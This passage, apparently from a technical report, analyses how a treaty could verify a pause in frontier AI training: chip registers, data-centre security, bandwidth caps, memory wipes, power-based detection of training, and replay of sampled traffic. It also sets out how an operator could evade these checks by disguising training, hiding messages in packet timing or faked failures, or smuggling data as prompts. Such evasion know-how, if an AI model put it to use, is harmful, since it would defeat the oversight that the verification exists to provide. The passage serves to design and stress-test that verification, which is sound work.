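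MIRI estimates that the new limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many groups of machines. This narrows the loophole but may not close it, despite MIRI's claim, since a determined government could pay double. The number of people involved is probably a bigger obstacle, because such a network would need tens of thousands of groups, with technicians visiting each one. A smaller run would need fewer groups, and better training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. The parties would therefore have to lower the threshold over time, which would bring more small owners onto the register.

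### How much might stay hidden

Published figures for undeclared compute range from 0.1% to 5%, and a figure of 15% often appears beside them. They measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Share of the world's compute that stays unmonitored | AI Futures Project, at the optimistic end of its 80% confidence interval |
| 0.25% | Share held by a covert project in one branch of Plan A | AI Futures Project's assumption of 500,000 H100-equivalents out of 200 million in 2029 |
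| 1.5% | Existing chips that the parties fail to locate | AI Futures Project's estimate, as reported by Astral Codex Ten |
| 5% | Share of its compute that a developer or state hides | Assumption in a 2026 Alignment Forum analysis |
| About 5% | Chips with no traceable owner | Roughly a million out of 20.2 million, from the figures in Koopmanschap and Barten |
| 15% | Median error in past intelligence counts of military assets | The same Alignment Forum analysis, comparing old estimates with the true totals |

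The 0.1% figure is a best case and shouldn't serve as the central estimate. The Alignment Forum analysis that raised the possibility of training thousands of small models, one to a rack, uses 5% as an illustration, not a measurement. Its author doubts that outsiders could tell whether China had diverted 5% of its own chips, which would be a smaller share of the world's chips. The rough count of untraced chips gives a similar figure, but many of those chips may belong to small companies that nobody has looked into.

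The 15% figure is the median error in intelligence agencies' past counts of things like tanks and warheads, which could be too high or too low. It isn't an estimate of hidden chips. The analysis expects chips to be easier to count than missiles, but half of the past counts were off by at least 15%, which is a reason to distrust any plan that needs intelligence agencies to be accurate to within 1%.

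To see what these shares could do, suppose that the world has 10 million H100-equivalents. Then 0.1% is 10,000 chips and 5% is 500,000. By the draft treaty's figures, an H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, an assumption on the generous side for a hidden site, one chip running for a year (31.5 million seconds) performs

990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.5 × 10^6 ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 operations.

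The 10,000 chips could therefore perform about 1.25 × 10^26 operations in a year, and the 500,000 chips could perform about 6.2 × 10^27. Epoch AI projected that 10 to 80 notable models would exceed 10^26 training operations by 2027. In a year, the smaller stock could train one model of that size, and the larger could train about 60, or one much bigger model. The draft treaty's ban starts at 10^24 operations, which the smaller stock would reach in three days and the larger in about an hour and a half.

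Even the optimistic figure leaves room for serious violations. Whether they would matter depends on how far ahead the cheat could get. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculated that a covert project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. That estimate depends partly on how many of the other side's research advances leak to the covert project.

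A larger hidden stock is also harder to keep secret. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 500,000 chips in one place would draw 650 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a visible, well-documented site with 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts. An evader would probably spread the chips out, say over 50 sites of 10,000. If the verifier had an independent 10% chance of finding each site, it would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^50). An evader with one such site would have a 90% chance of escaping notice. The 10% is invented, but the comparison suggests that verifiers can be more confident of excluding a 5% stock than a 0.1% one.

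### Securing the declared site

Once the chips are in declared buildings, the verifier has to make sure that nobody removes them or adds others, and that no cable bypasses the monitoring equipment. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* assumes that the operator owns the building while the verifier installs monitors and sends inspectors. Under this arrangement the guards work for the operator, so the verifier can't rely on them.

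A secure perimeter with few gates means there are fewer places to watch. Ordinary commercial security may not be enough. *Why Data Centers Want James Bond–Style Security Consultants* (McEvoy) describes a hired tester who slipped through a gap in a data centre's barbed-wire fence, although the site had cameras and alarms throughout. Shared buildings are riskier, because companies often rent space next to their competitors. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that a tenant can walk in and plant a spying device or alter hardware. An agreement should probably require monitored chips to be kept in a separate building, or at least a separate sealed hall.

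Inspectors at the gates would log people, vehicles and equipment, and check every chip that enters or leaves against the register. A rack sent out for repair should come back with the same serial numbers. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, and five include tamper-proof cameras. Cameras can cover doors and the outsides of racks without showing anyone's screen.

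Cables need a separate inspection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes network taps on every information-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world, since data could bypass the taps through a single missed wire. Inspectors would follow each cable from the racks to a tap or a sealed end, compare the result with the approved wiring plan, and repeat the check after maintenance. Cankaya adds air-gapping, cutting the cluster off from every outside network except through the monitored route.

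Hidden rooms and ducts are easiest to find before the builders close the walls and floors, so verifiers should visit new sites during construction. In an existing building, they would have to measure the interior against the plans and look for more power or cooling than the declared racks need, which is slower and less certain. If an old building is too complicated to inspect properly, moving the chips to another building may be easier than resolving disputes over the old one.

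The monitoring devices also need checking, because the operator might tamper with them and the verifier might have built them to spy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues want both sides to vet the taps. One way is to build more devices than the site needs, let each side pick some at random to take apart, and install the rest under seal. After installation, inspectors would keep removing a random few and comparing them with the agreed design.

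Random checks work well against widespread tampering but less well against a single altered device. If one of a site's 400 devices has been altered and inspectors examine 40 at random each month, they have a 10% chance of finding it in any month and about a 72% chance over a year. Inspectors should therefore examine the devices on the site's main outside connections at every visit and check the rest at random.

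## Limiting traffic and memory, and accounting for spare capacity

Once inspectors have counted the chips and secured the building, the parties can make the machines bad at training by cutting or slowing the links between racks and erasing each rack's memory at intervals. They can also check that approved work uses nearly all of the machines' capacity. Most of these measures don't require anyone to read customers' prompts or model weights, so rivals might accept them more readily than checks that do.

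### Removing the backend network

The simplest restriction is to unplug the backend network, the fast links that carry gradients between racks. A rack of 72 chips, each with a 400-gigabit port, can send 3.6 terabytes a second over these links. An inspector can see whether the cables are there.

Most inference can do without fast links between racks, but some large services would need changes. Operators often process prompts on one group of chips and generate the answers on another, passing along the numbers the model has computed from the conversation so far (the key-value cache). At an assumed 30 KB per token, the cache for a 100,000-token conversation is 3 GB. To avoid sending this much data between racks, operators would have to rewrite their software so that each conversation stays inside one rack. Alternatively, the parties could allow fast links within small groups of racks, but this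 would also make more connected computing power available for training.

Unplugging the backend network does little by itself, because gradients can travel over the frontend network instead, so the frontend needs a limit too. One rough forum estimate is that frontend capacity is about 1 terabyte a second per rack. At that rate, a 1-terabyte update for a trillion-weight model, stored at one byte per weight, would take about a second to send, while computing it might take ten.

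### Capping the frontend

Forum discussions mention caps of 10 MB or 100 KB a second for each rack. Sending the full update would then take:

- 1 TB ÷ 10 MB/s = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours
- 1 TB ÷ 100 KB/s = 10,000,000 seconds, or about 116 days

A run that shared a full update at each of 10,000 steps would spend about 32 years on transfers under the looser cap.

Text needs far less. In 2025 Google processed about 480 trillion tokens a month, and late that year it had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 30,000 racks of 100. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the average rack handled

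480 × 10^12 ÷ (30,000 × 2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 6,200 tokens a second,

which is about 20 KB at three or four bytes a token. (One forum version of this estimate gives 12 billion tokens per rack per second. That is a slip, though its figure of 20 KB is right.)

Some racks may need more than 100 KB. Some of Google's chips were presumably doing other work, so the ones answering prompts carried more than the average, and demand has peaks. Another forum estimate puts a typical text rack at a few megabytes a second, which is under the looser cap but over the tighter one. Both estimates are rough, so the parties should check operators' real traffic totals before choosing a number.

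Operators also need a faster way to load models, since a 1 TB model would take about 28 hours through a 10 MB/s cap. Weights could come through a separate fast channel that accepts only files matching the approved list.

Video needs more bandwidth than these limits allow. One stream at 5 megabits a second uses 625 KB a second, six times the tighter cap, and the looser cap has room for only 16 streams per rack. A rack that handled 1,000 streams at once would need 625 MB a second, and at that speed the full update would take 27 minutes. Generating video requires a high limit on outgoing data, which would also let a rack share gradients. Processing video from a screen or camera requires a high limit on incoming data, which could let a rack receive new weights while it generates rollouts for a training run elsewhere. The parties should set the two limits separately and raise only the one that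 a rack's approved work needs.

### Training that rarely communicates

The 32-year figure assumes that every copy of the model shares a full update after every step. Researchers have spent several years developing methods that avoid this, mostly to train across distant data centres or on volunteers' machines. In DiLoCo, each copy trains alone for many steps and then shares the total change. Later methods also compress the change, for example by sending only its largest entries.

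Compressed methods work well at moderate sizes. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced one called SparseLoCo, which gave better results than DiLoCo with 16 copies of a 2-billion-weight model that exchanged 6.25% of the entries every 50 steps. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes using SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-weight model over the internet. Each participant could upload at most 110 megabits (about 14 MB) a second, which is close to the looser cap, and download at most about 62 MB a second. Exchanging updates took 70 seconds per round, after roughly 20 minutes of computing, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, needed 8.3 minutes per round for a model one-seventh the size.

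*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports a test with a 12-billion-weight model in which machines in separate locations exchanged data entirely while their chips were computing. The newest method, in *SPICE* (2026), trained almost as fast when its developers slowed the connection from 10 gigabits a second to 1. But 1 gigabit a second is 125 MB a second, over twelve times the looser cap, so this result doesn't show how fast the method would train under that cap.

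One published forum estimate applies the Covenant-72B settings to a trillion-weight model under the 10 MB cap. The copies exchange updates every 30 steps and compress them 146-fold, starting from 4 bytes per weight:

- size of an update: 4 TB ÷ 146 ≈ 27 GB
- time to send it: 27 GB ÷ 10 MB/s ≈ 46 minutes
- computing time between exchanges: 30 steps × 10 seconds = 5 minutes

Each 5 minutes of computing therefore takes about 50 minutes in all, a 10-fold slowdown. Nobody has tested this at the relevant size. Covenant-72B is far smaller than a frontier model and used about 20 copies, whereas a large data centre would have thousands. Its developers also didn't train the same model in the ordinary way for comparison. The estimate leaves out the time to receive the other copies' updates, which could make the slowdown worse. A developer could reduce the slowdown by waiting longer between exchanges,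 but this would lower the model's quality somewhat.

With the same settings, the 100 KB cap slows training about 900-fold. A determined developer would adapt its methods to the cap, so the real slowdown would probably be smaller. Caps also do little against models small enough to train inside one rack, or against generating rollouts, which are mostly text. But they are cheap and easy to inspect, and the parties could tighten them as training methods improve. To close more of the gap, the parties would also have to limit what a rack can store.

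### Wiping the memory

A rack that trains on its own copy of a model builds up changes to the weights over days or weeks, and a memory wipe destroys them. To continue the secret run, the operator has to bring the changed model back in through the capped connection. Compression helps much less here, because a wiped rack has lost all of the earlier updates as well as the latest one.

The difficulty is proving that the operator has erased everything. Software on the rack could report a wipe that never happened, so the verifier makes the operator fill the memory with something else:

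1. The operator stops the rack's work and cuts it off from other machines.
2. The verifier sends a short random number called a seed.
3. The rack uses the seed to calculate random-looking data that fills all of its memory.
4. The verifier asks for the contents of locations chosen at random, and allows about a millisecond for each answer.
5. If every answer is correct and on time, the rack reloads approved software and weights and goes back to work.

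The data must be slow to recalculate. Otherwise the operator could keep a hidden model in memory and work out each answer when the verifier asked for it. In the test described below, each stored value L(n) is a hash (a short fingerprint) of other values calculated before it:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

To recreate a missing value, the rack would have to recreate the values it depends on, and the values those depend on. The check is sound if q < γ, where q is the number of hashes the rack can calculate within the time limit and γ is the smallest number it needs to recreate a missing value. The test processor calculated 40.9 million hashes a second, so q was 40,900 for a one-millisecond limit, and the engineers set γ at 65,536.

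A second machine could also calculate the answers. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues note in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) that earlier software methods avoided this problem by assuming that the device had no outside help. They designed three protocols and proved them secure even with a helper, if the device's communication with the helper is fairly slow. Machines in a data centre can reach each other in microseconds, so the verifier would still have to disconnect a rack from its neighbours or wipe them all at the same time. Wiping one disk or tray at a time would also fail, because the operator could move the hidden data from one to the next.

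The wipe has to cover nearly all of the memory. If it covered 99% of the 13 TB of fast memory in an NVL72 rack, it would leave 130 GB, enough for a 65-billion-weight model at two bytes per weight. To rule out even a 1 GB model, the wipe has to cover all but 0.008%. If the operator held back 1 GB, about 39,000 random challenges would give the verifier a 95% chance of detecting it, which takes 39 seconds at a millisecond each. Including the disks, a rack may have 500 TB to check. A 95% chance of detecting 1 GB then takes 1.5 million challenges, or 25 minutes if the verifier sends them one at a time.

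Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes the firm's first tests. The engineers started with a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, and erased all of its attached disk and more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of working memory. They then timed the method on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Only values that are hard enough to recreate can serve as challenges, and filling 130 GiB with them in one piece would have meant calculating about 2,000 times as many values as the memory could hold. That would have taken 61 hours. Splitting the memory into chunks made the job much faster, and scaling up the results gave 43 minutes for one tray of a GB200 rack, leaving out the disks. (These are corrected figures. The original post had counted some values that were too easy to recreate.)

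Disks were the bottleneck. The engineers took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill a 1 TB drive. Its advertised speed was 4,000 MB a second, but it slowed down after the first 12 GiB and averaged about 160 MB a second. Amodo Design estimates that, at that speed, filling the 15 TB of disks in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours.

Amodo Design did not wipe a rack, though some forum discussions say it did so in 24 hours and left over 100 TB unwiped. The 24 hours is extrapolated from one drive and assumes that the others fill one after another. A forum writer calculated the 100 TB from the firm's estimates of spare storage inside the drives, which ordinary software can't reach. That calculation assumes that the operator has tampered with its own drives. Amodo Design expects a minimal operating system to bring the unwipeable memory below 1 GiB, but that would not deal with drives that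 have been tampered with.

The most promising fix is to keep disks out of the racks and load approved weights from a shared store outside them. The wipe would then take about 43 minutes if all the trays ran it at once, and the hidden storage in the drives would no longer matter. Amodo Design also plans to try filling several disks in parallel and wiping only part of a system each time. Network switches also have memory, and the firm has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

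Another suggestion is to keep the backend cables and connect them to a few servers that belong to the verifier. These servers would send random data straight into a rack's memory and check that it came back unchanged. At 4 TB a second, sending 500 TB would take about two minutes, but ordinary disks couldn't store it that fast, so this fix also works best without disks.

The value of a wipe depends on how often it happens and how much data the rack can receive between wipes. The table assumes each wipe takes 43 minutes.

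| Working time between wipes | Most data received at 10 MB/s | Most data received at 100 KB/s | Time lost to wiping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 864 GB | 8.6 GB | 3% |
| 1 hour | 36 GB | 360 MB | 42% |
| 5 minutes | 3 GB | 30 MB | 90% |

A daily wipe with the looser cap gives little protection, since 864 GB is most of a trillion-weight model. With the tighter cap, a daily wipe would keep out all but quite small models and take up only 3% of the operator's time. Wiping every few minutes isn't practical at present speeds.

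### Accounting for spare capacity

The verifier can check that approved work leaves no capacity for anything else, instead of emptying a rack. Scher and Thiergart's proposed register of chip use relies on this idea, and Baker and colleagues base their whole framework on it.

In a proof of memory, the rack keeps serving customers while random data fills the memory that the approved model doesn't need. The verifier keeps issuing challenges to check that the data is still there, much as in a wipe. It is hard to decide how much memory the approved work needs, because the key-value caches grow and shrink with every conversation. The verifier could re-run a sample of the work to measure it, but any error in the estimate leaves space where the operator could hide something.

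In a proof of work, the verifier sets puzzles that take a known amount of arithmetic, and the chips solve them whenever they aren't doing approved work. If the puzzles and the approved work together use nearly all of the chips' capacity, little remains for training. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100-equivalents and the verifier can account for 95% of their capacity. The remaining 5% equals 5,000 chips, which could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about six days at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. The accounting therefore has to be very accurate to rule out violations at a large site.

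Inference makes such accuracy hard to achieve. When a model writes an answer, its chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, and the arithmetic circuits often run at less than half their capacity. Filling the spare capacity with puzzles uses extra electricity and could slow the answers down. Operators' own counts can also be misleading. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10^25 operations whose chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. Measuring sample jobs on real chips would be safer than relying on a theoretical count. Scher and Thiergart thought basic accounting could be ready in under a year, but estimated two to six years for proof-of-work methods that cover the common uses of AI chips.

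Nobody had demonstrated a robust version of either proof when forum writers took up the idea. One analyst first called their feasibility an open question, but after further discussion judged proof of memory probably workable and expected a prototype within months. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) offers related methods that infer how busy a chip is from the timing of calculations and the state of its memory, even if the operator controls both the chip and its host computer. These methods give statistical signs of activity, which is weaker than proof that nothing else ran.

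A power meter looks like an easier way to do the accounting, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a meter would miss. Power draw is

P = r·F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is everything else, such as idle draw and cooling. The meter shows only P, and the operator can change r. On an Nvidia A100 chip, the energy per operation for one common number format ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on which numbers the chip multiplied. An operator could run its declared work cheaply, let the verifier assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on something else.

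Kimpson and Baker's team express the result as β, the largest amount of hidden work that the power record can't rule out, as a share of what the chip could have done in that time. Even if the verifier also knows the declared number format, β could be as high as 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a simpler format that runs twice as fast. That figure assumes that everything favours the cheat at once. In real pairs of runs that used the same total energy, the cheating run hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so a verifier can't account for spare capacity with a power meter alone.

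If the verifier re-runs the declared work, measures its energy use and knows the chip's clock speed, β falls to 0.34. No deployed method can establish the clock speed, and without it β stays near 1. β falls further, to 0.059, if the verifier can also assume that the hidden work needs as much energy per operation as two measured language-model workloads, and that the chip never drops to its lowest idle power. That would be close to the accuracy that accounting needs, but it depends on several assumptions about what a cheat would do. The measurements also come from one type of chip and its built-in energy counter.

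### Using power and other signals to recognise training

Power measurements may be more useful for identifying the kind of work. The weight update at the end of each training step involves little arithmetic but a lot of reading from and writing to memory, so power dips briefly. Inference lacks this dip because it doesn't update the weights.

The cheapest sensors to use are those already built into the chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) recorded nine built-in readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine types of Nvidia chip. A classifier trained on about 1,400 runs was 98.2% accurate at distinguishing training from other runs, but it wrongly flagged about 3% of the other runs as training. If that rate held in service, a verifier checking 10,000 inference jobs a day would get about 300 false alarms.

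Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented 20 families of disguise and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the rest. It still averaged 92%, but scored only 43–87% on the hardest cases. It also needs training examples from similar hardware, since versions trained on consumer chips often did worse than chance on data-centre chips. A bigger problem is that the operator controls the software that reports these readings and could falsify them. The method needs tamper-proof counters, which Kimpson's team says do not yet exist.

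A probe outside the chip avoids this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data.

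Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88%, depending on the model, under the fourth, which mixes small amounts of training into ordinary inference. Adding a rule that checks for the power dip raised this to at least 98%, though they acknowledge that they tried only a limited set of disguises. In an informal experiment described on a forum, an AI model wrote a training program whose power draw traced the outline of a reclining man. The person who posted it took this as a sign that operators could fake a power signal fairly easily, but nobody tested the result against a detector.

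The verifier could also learn what approved work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this with a current sensor on one H200. The detector learned only from recordings of the declared work (reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle), yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous use it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm means only that the work wasn't declared, which suits a rule based on an approved list.

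This method depends on recordings that include every kind of approved work and no training. If the recordings leave out a kind of approved work, the detector usually raises constant alarms when that work runs, so the verifier notices the mistake. But if the operator trains during the recording, the detector can learn to accept training. In one test, one kind of training went completely undetected when training made up about 5% of the recording that set the alarm threshold. Inspectors should therefore be present for the recordings to make sure that only approved work runs. Kimpson also recommends occasionally running known training that looks as much like the approved work as possible, to confirm that the alarm still goes off. The recordings must also span several days, because a detector using a reference from a single day flagged 29% of ordinary answer-writing on other days.

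The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, and the disguises didn't adapt to the detector. A commercial data centre runs many models under changing loads, and each would need its own recordings. Tests against people trying hard to cheat would be more informative. According to Amodo, the start-up Lucid Computing has equipped racks of H100 servers for this purpose, with a government-funded team that attacks the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. For now, it makes sense to use such sensors to supplement network records, as in Cankaya's design, which relies mainly on taps and treats other mechanisms as optional.

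Putting a probe on every chip would also take a lot of equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers using a single meter on a building's power supply instead. When thousands of chips train together, they alternate between computing and exchanging updates about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls at the same pace. In simulations, a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a meter checked every five minutes would give about three false alarms a day.

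Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step evaded the detector. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale training experiments, this disguise required 93–267% more computing to produce an equally good model. These results look encouraging, but the power data came from a mathematical model instead of a real data centre, and other work with a regular rhythm can cause false alarms.

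Removing the backend network might also weaken this signal. The method relies on chips across the building working in step, which isn't necessary when racks rarely exchange updates. Meters on individual racks could still detect the pattern of training inside each one, but the verifier would have to install and protect many more devices.

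## Recording traffic and re-running a random sample

Traffic caps, memory wipes and power sensors all leave some doubt about what the chips are computing. A more direct check is to record what enters and leaves the machines and then repeat some of the work. A rule based on an approved list needs this check anyway. If no approved program can reproduce the recorded output, either something else was running or the record is wrong.

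### Following one request

Cankaya's overview for MIRI traces a single request through such a system. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The prompt reaches a group of racks over a frontend link, and the answer leaves the same way. Both pass through a network tap, which handles them as part of one stream of bytes that also carries other users' requests, file transfers and engineers' commands.

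The tap divides the stream into groups of packets (the small units in which networks send data) and computes a hash of each group. Each hash is a commitment, like the ones that identify approved weights, so the operator can't secretly change the record once the verifier has the hash.

The hashes leave the building on an optical fibre. A glass splitter divides the light in two, so both parties receive and store the same hashes. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The last digits of a timestamp could hide a message, so the tap sends no timestamps and each party records when the hashes arrive.

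The operator keeps the plaintext, or whatever is needed to regenerate it, and a manifest that lists what the traffic was. One entry might match a certain run of hashes to the answer to a certain request. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because each challenge tests part of it.

Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and challenges the operator to account for them:

1. The operator supplies the matching plaintext, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
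2. Computers in an isolated room on the site rebuild the prompt and the answer, and check them against the manifest and the stored hashes.
3. The computers run the declared program and weights on the prompt and compare the result with the recorded answer.
4. They check that the program and weights are on the approved list and, if the agreement restricts how people use models, that the request was allowed.
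5. They compare their verdicts and release the result. If all is well, it need contain only the hashes that they checked.

The verifier never reads the contract, as long as the room keeps its secrets.

A challenge can fail in three ways:

- **The plaintext is missing or doesn't match its hash.** The operator has failed outright, since it had agreed to keep the record.
- **The replay gives a different answer.** The declared settings may be false, the equipment may be faulty, or the work may not be what the operator claimed. The parties have to investigate.
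- **The computers disagree.** Each party supplies its own computer for the replay. If their verdicts differ, no result leaves the room and the parties investigate the disagreement.

The verifier has to trust the machine that compares the answers, because a machine under the operator's control could report a match every time. A replay machine that the verifier trusts can also read the program and weights and check whether they are on the approved list. If only the operator trusted the machine, the verifier could still check the sizes of the inputs and outputs, which might be enough for a rule based on compartments.

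It is hard to build a fast AI chip that a suspicious government will trust. Cankaya suggests pairing a fast untrusted computer with a simple trusted one. The trusted computer sends the recorded prompt to the fast one, then checks the new output against the recorded answer. The fast computer can't fake a match because it never receives the recorded answer.

### How many computations to repeat

The verifier doesn't need to repeat everything. If it checks each computation with probability p, its chance of catching at least one of n false ones is

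1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the replay machines have 1% of the site's computing power, and repeating a computation takes ten times as much computing power as doing it the first time, because software written for the operator's chips runs slowly on other hardware. The verifier can repeat one computation in a thousand, so p = 0.01 ÷ 10 = 0.001. The verifier has a 63% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 1,000 computations and a 95% chance of catching one that falsifies 3,000.

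These numbers are reassuring only if each computation is small, because one false entry in the manifest could otherwise hide a whole training run. An average request, with about 6,000 tokens of prompt and answer, takes roughly 1.2 × 10^15 operations to repeat on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Suppose the agreement limits each computation to 10^17 operations, which allows much longer requests. Then 3,000 false computations would total at most 3 × 10^20 operations, less than a thousandth of the draft treaty's limit of 10^24.

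Checking one computation in a thousand is still a lot of work at a large site. Cankaya's example site has 200,000 chips and handles about 17 billion requests a day, so the verifier would have to repeat 17 million a day. A verifier that only wants to limit the false share of the work needs far fewer checks. When a share f of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k, however many records there are. The table applies this formula to Cankaya's site, on the assumption that false requests use as much computing as genuine ones and that each chip is an H100 running at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier.

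| Checks that find nothing wrong | False share ruled out with 95% confidence | Equivalent in chips | Time for that many chips to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 2.95% | 5,900 | 5 days |
| 1,000 | Above 0.30% | 600 | 7 weeks |
| 3,000 | Above 0.10% | 200 | 5 months |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | 60 | 16 months |

Training takes time, so the verifier has many chances to detect it. If the verifier checks 3,000 random records a day, an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records has a 5% chance of escaping detection on one day, but less than one chance in a billion of escaping it every day for a week. This should deter an operator that wants to stay hidden, since detecting one false record could expose the whole scheme. The verifier should choose which records to check only after it has received the hashes, so that the operator can't predict the choice.

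The formulas also assume that every check of a false record exposes it. If a check exposes a false record only half the time, the effective value of p falls to 0.0005, and the chance of catching 3,000 false computations drops from 95% to 78%. Sampling also covers only what the operator recorded, so it misses any computation that sends nothing past the tap.

An accurate answer also doesn't prove that the chips were as busy as the operator says. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could overstate how much computing its declared work needed and use the difference for something else. They think the hardest version to detect is code that includes calculations that don't affect the output, which the operator then skips. Requiring operators to use listed programs would help, because reviewers could look for such calculations before approving a program.

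### Where the taps go

Taps are much cheaper on the frontend than on the backend. Cankaya estimates that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the upfront cost of the site, while optical taps on the backend would add about 0.2–1.5%. The frontend estimate assumes that total traffic is no more than about a hundred times the volume of prompts and answers at full load, but Cankaya's overview lists the real mix of traffic as an open question.

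The frontend carries less data than the backend, and it is easier to cover because everything that enters or leaves the site has to pass through a few fibres. A short delay hardly matters to someone waiting for a chatbot's reply, but on the backend it can slow down chips working on the same calculation. An auditor can also interpret prompts and answers, whereas the backend's intermediate numbers mean little without the text they came from.

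Glass fibre is easier to tap than copper. A splitter, made by fusing two strands together, diverts part of the light without interrupting the rest. Copper cables are common over short distances inside racks, and a tap on one has to decode the electrical signal and send it on again. Developing such a tap would need the cooperation of the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and nacicankaya expects that manufacturing could not start for at least a year.

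Network taps are already common outside AI. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Verifying a training pause differs from existing uses because neither side trusts the other's equipment.

A frontend tap makes it hard to get the results of secret computing out of the site, but it doesn't stop the computing itself. If racks still had fast links to each other behind the tap, they could train together without sending anything past it. Unplugging the backend closes most of this gap, because the racks can then communicate only over frontend links, each of which the verifier can tap. If the parties keep fast links within small groups of racks, the taps would go on the links into and out of each group. Cankaya suggests groups of a few hundred chips for inference. The verifier could also tap a random sample of the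 backend links inside a group, which would be cheaper than recording them all.

### Fingerprinting everything at the boundary

Hashing the content of the traffic isn't enough, because an operator could hide messages in the way it sends the data. To address this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) proposes a gateway device that all traffic in and out of a cluster has to pass through.

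The device sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts internet traffic. If the internal links are also encrypted, the device hashes the encrypted traffic, and the operator stores the keys so that auditors can decrypt the traffic later.

The device first overwrites the header fields in each packet that the sender can fill with arbitrary values, because a replay of the model wouldn't check them and they could carry hidden messages. Some of the new values have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack connections. Whoever chose these values could also use them to send a message, so the two parties choose them together. Each commits to a random number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two numbers so that neither party controls the result.

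Packet timing can also carry messages, so the device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. On a 100-gigabit link, a 10-millisecond window has room for about 625,000 small packets. An operator that varied the number in each window could still send log₂(625,000) ≈ 19 bits per window, or about 1,900 bits a second. It could send much more by varying the order of packets from different connections. The design therefore fixes the number of packets each connection sends per window and the order of packets across connections.

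The device cleans the traffic, hashes the content, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Optical splitters let each party watch what the other's processors send, so neither has to trust a chip made by its rival.

The operator of a large site might have to store about 7,000 TB of traffic a day. The Oxford paper's example is a site with 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. Chatbots often send each token in its own message with about 200 bytes of formatting, which adds up to 80 GB a second. The tokens themselves take up only about 140 TB a day at 4 bytes each, so an operator that can regenerate the formatting exactly could store far less. Cankaya and colleagues expect the cost of storage to be negligible compared with that of the data centre.

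A few hidden channels remain. For example, an operator could fake a machine failure and encode information in the point at which an answer breaks off. A site of this size should have about 96 real hardware failures a day, and the break-off point in an answer of up to 8,000 tokens can carry about 13 bits. An operator who faked failures at the normal rate could therefore leak about 1,200 bits a day, which is enough for a short message but far too few for a model. The verifier can also check the records for unusual failure rates.

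The design doesn't limit hidden data in incoming traffic, except by capping the total. Users can type anything, so an operator could disguise data for its own machines as prompts. The design also assumes that the site has no other route to the outside, such as radio signals or the power lines.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation of it at about 39 megabits a second. Other engineers have built machines that clean traffic at 100 gigabits a second, but the owners of those machines trusted them. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months. They estimate that the largest remaining leak is in the text of the answers, because a replay doesn't always reproduce it exactly.

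### Why an honest replay can differ

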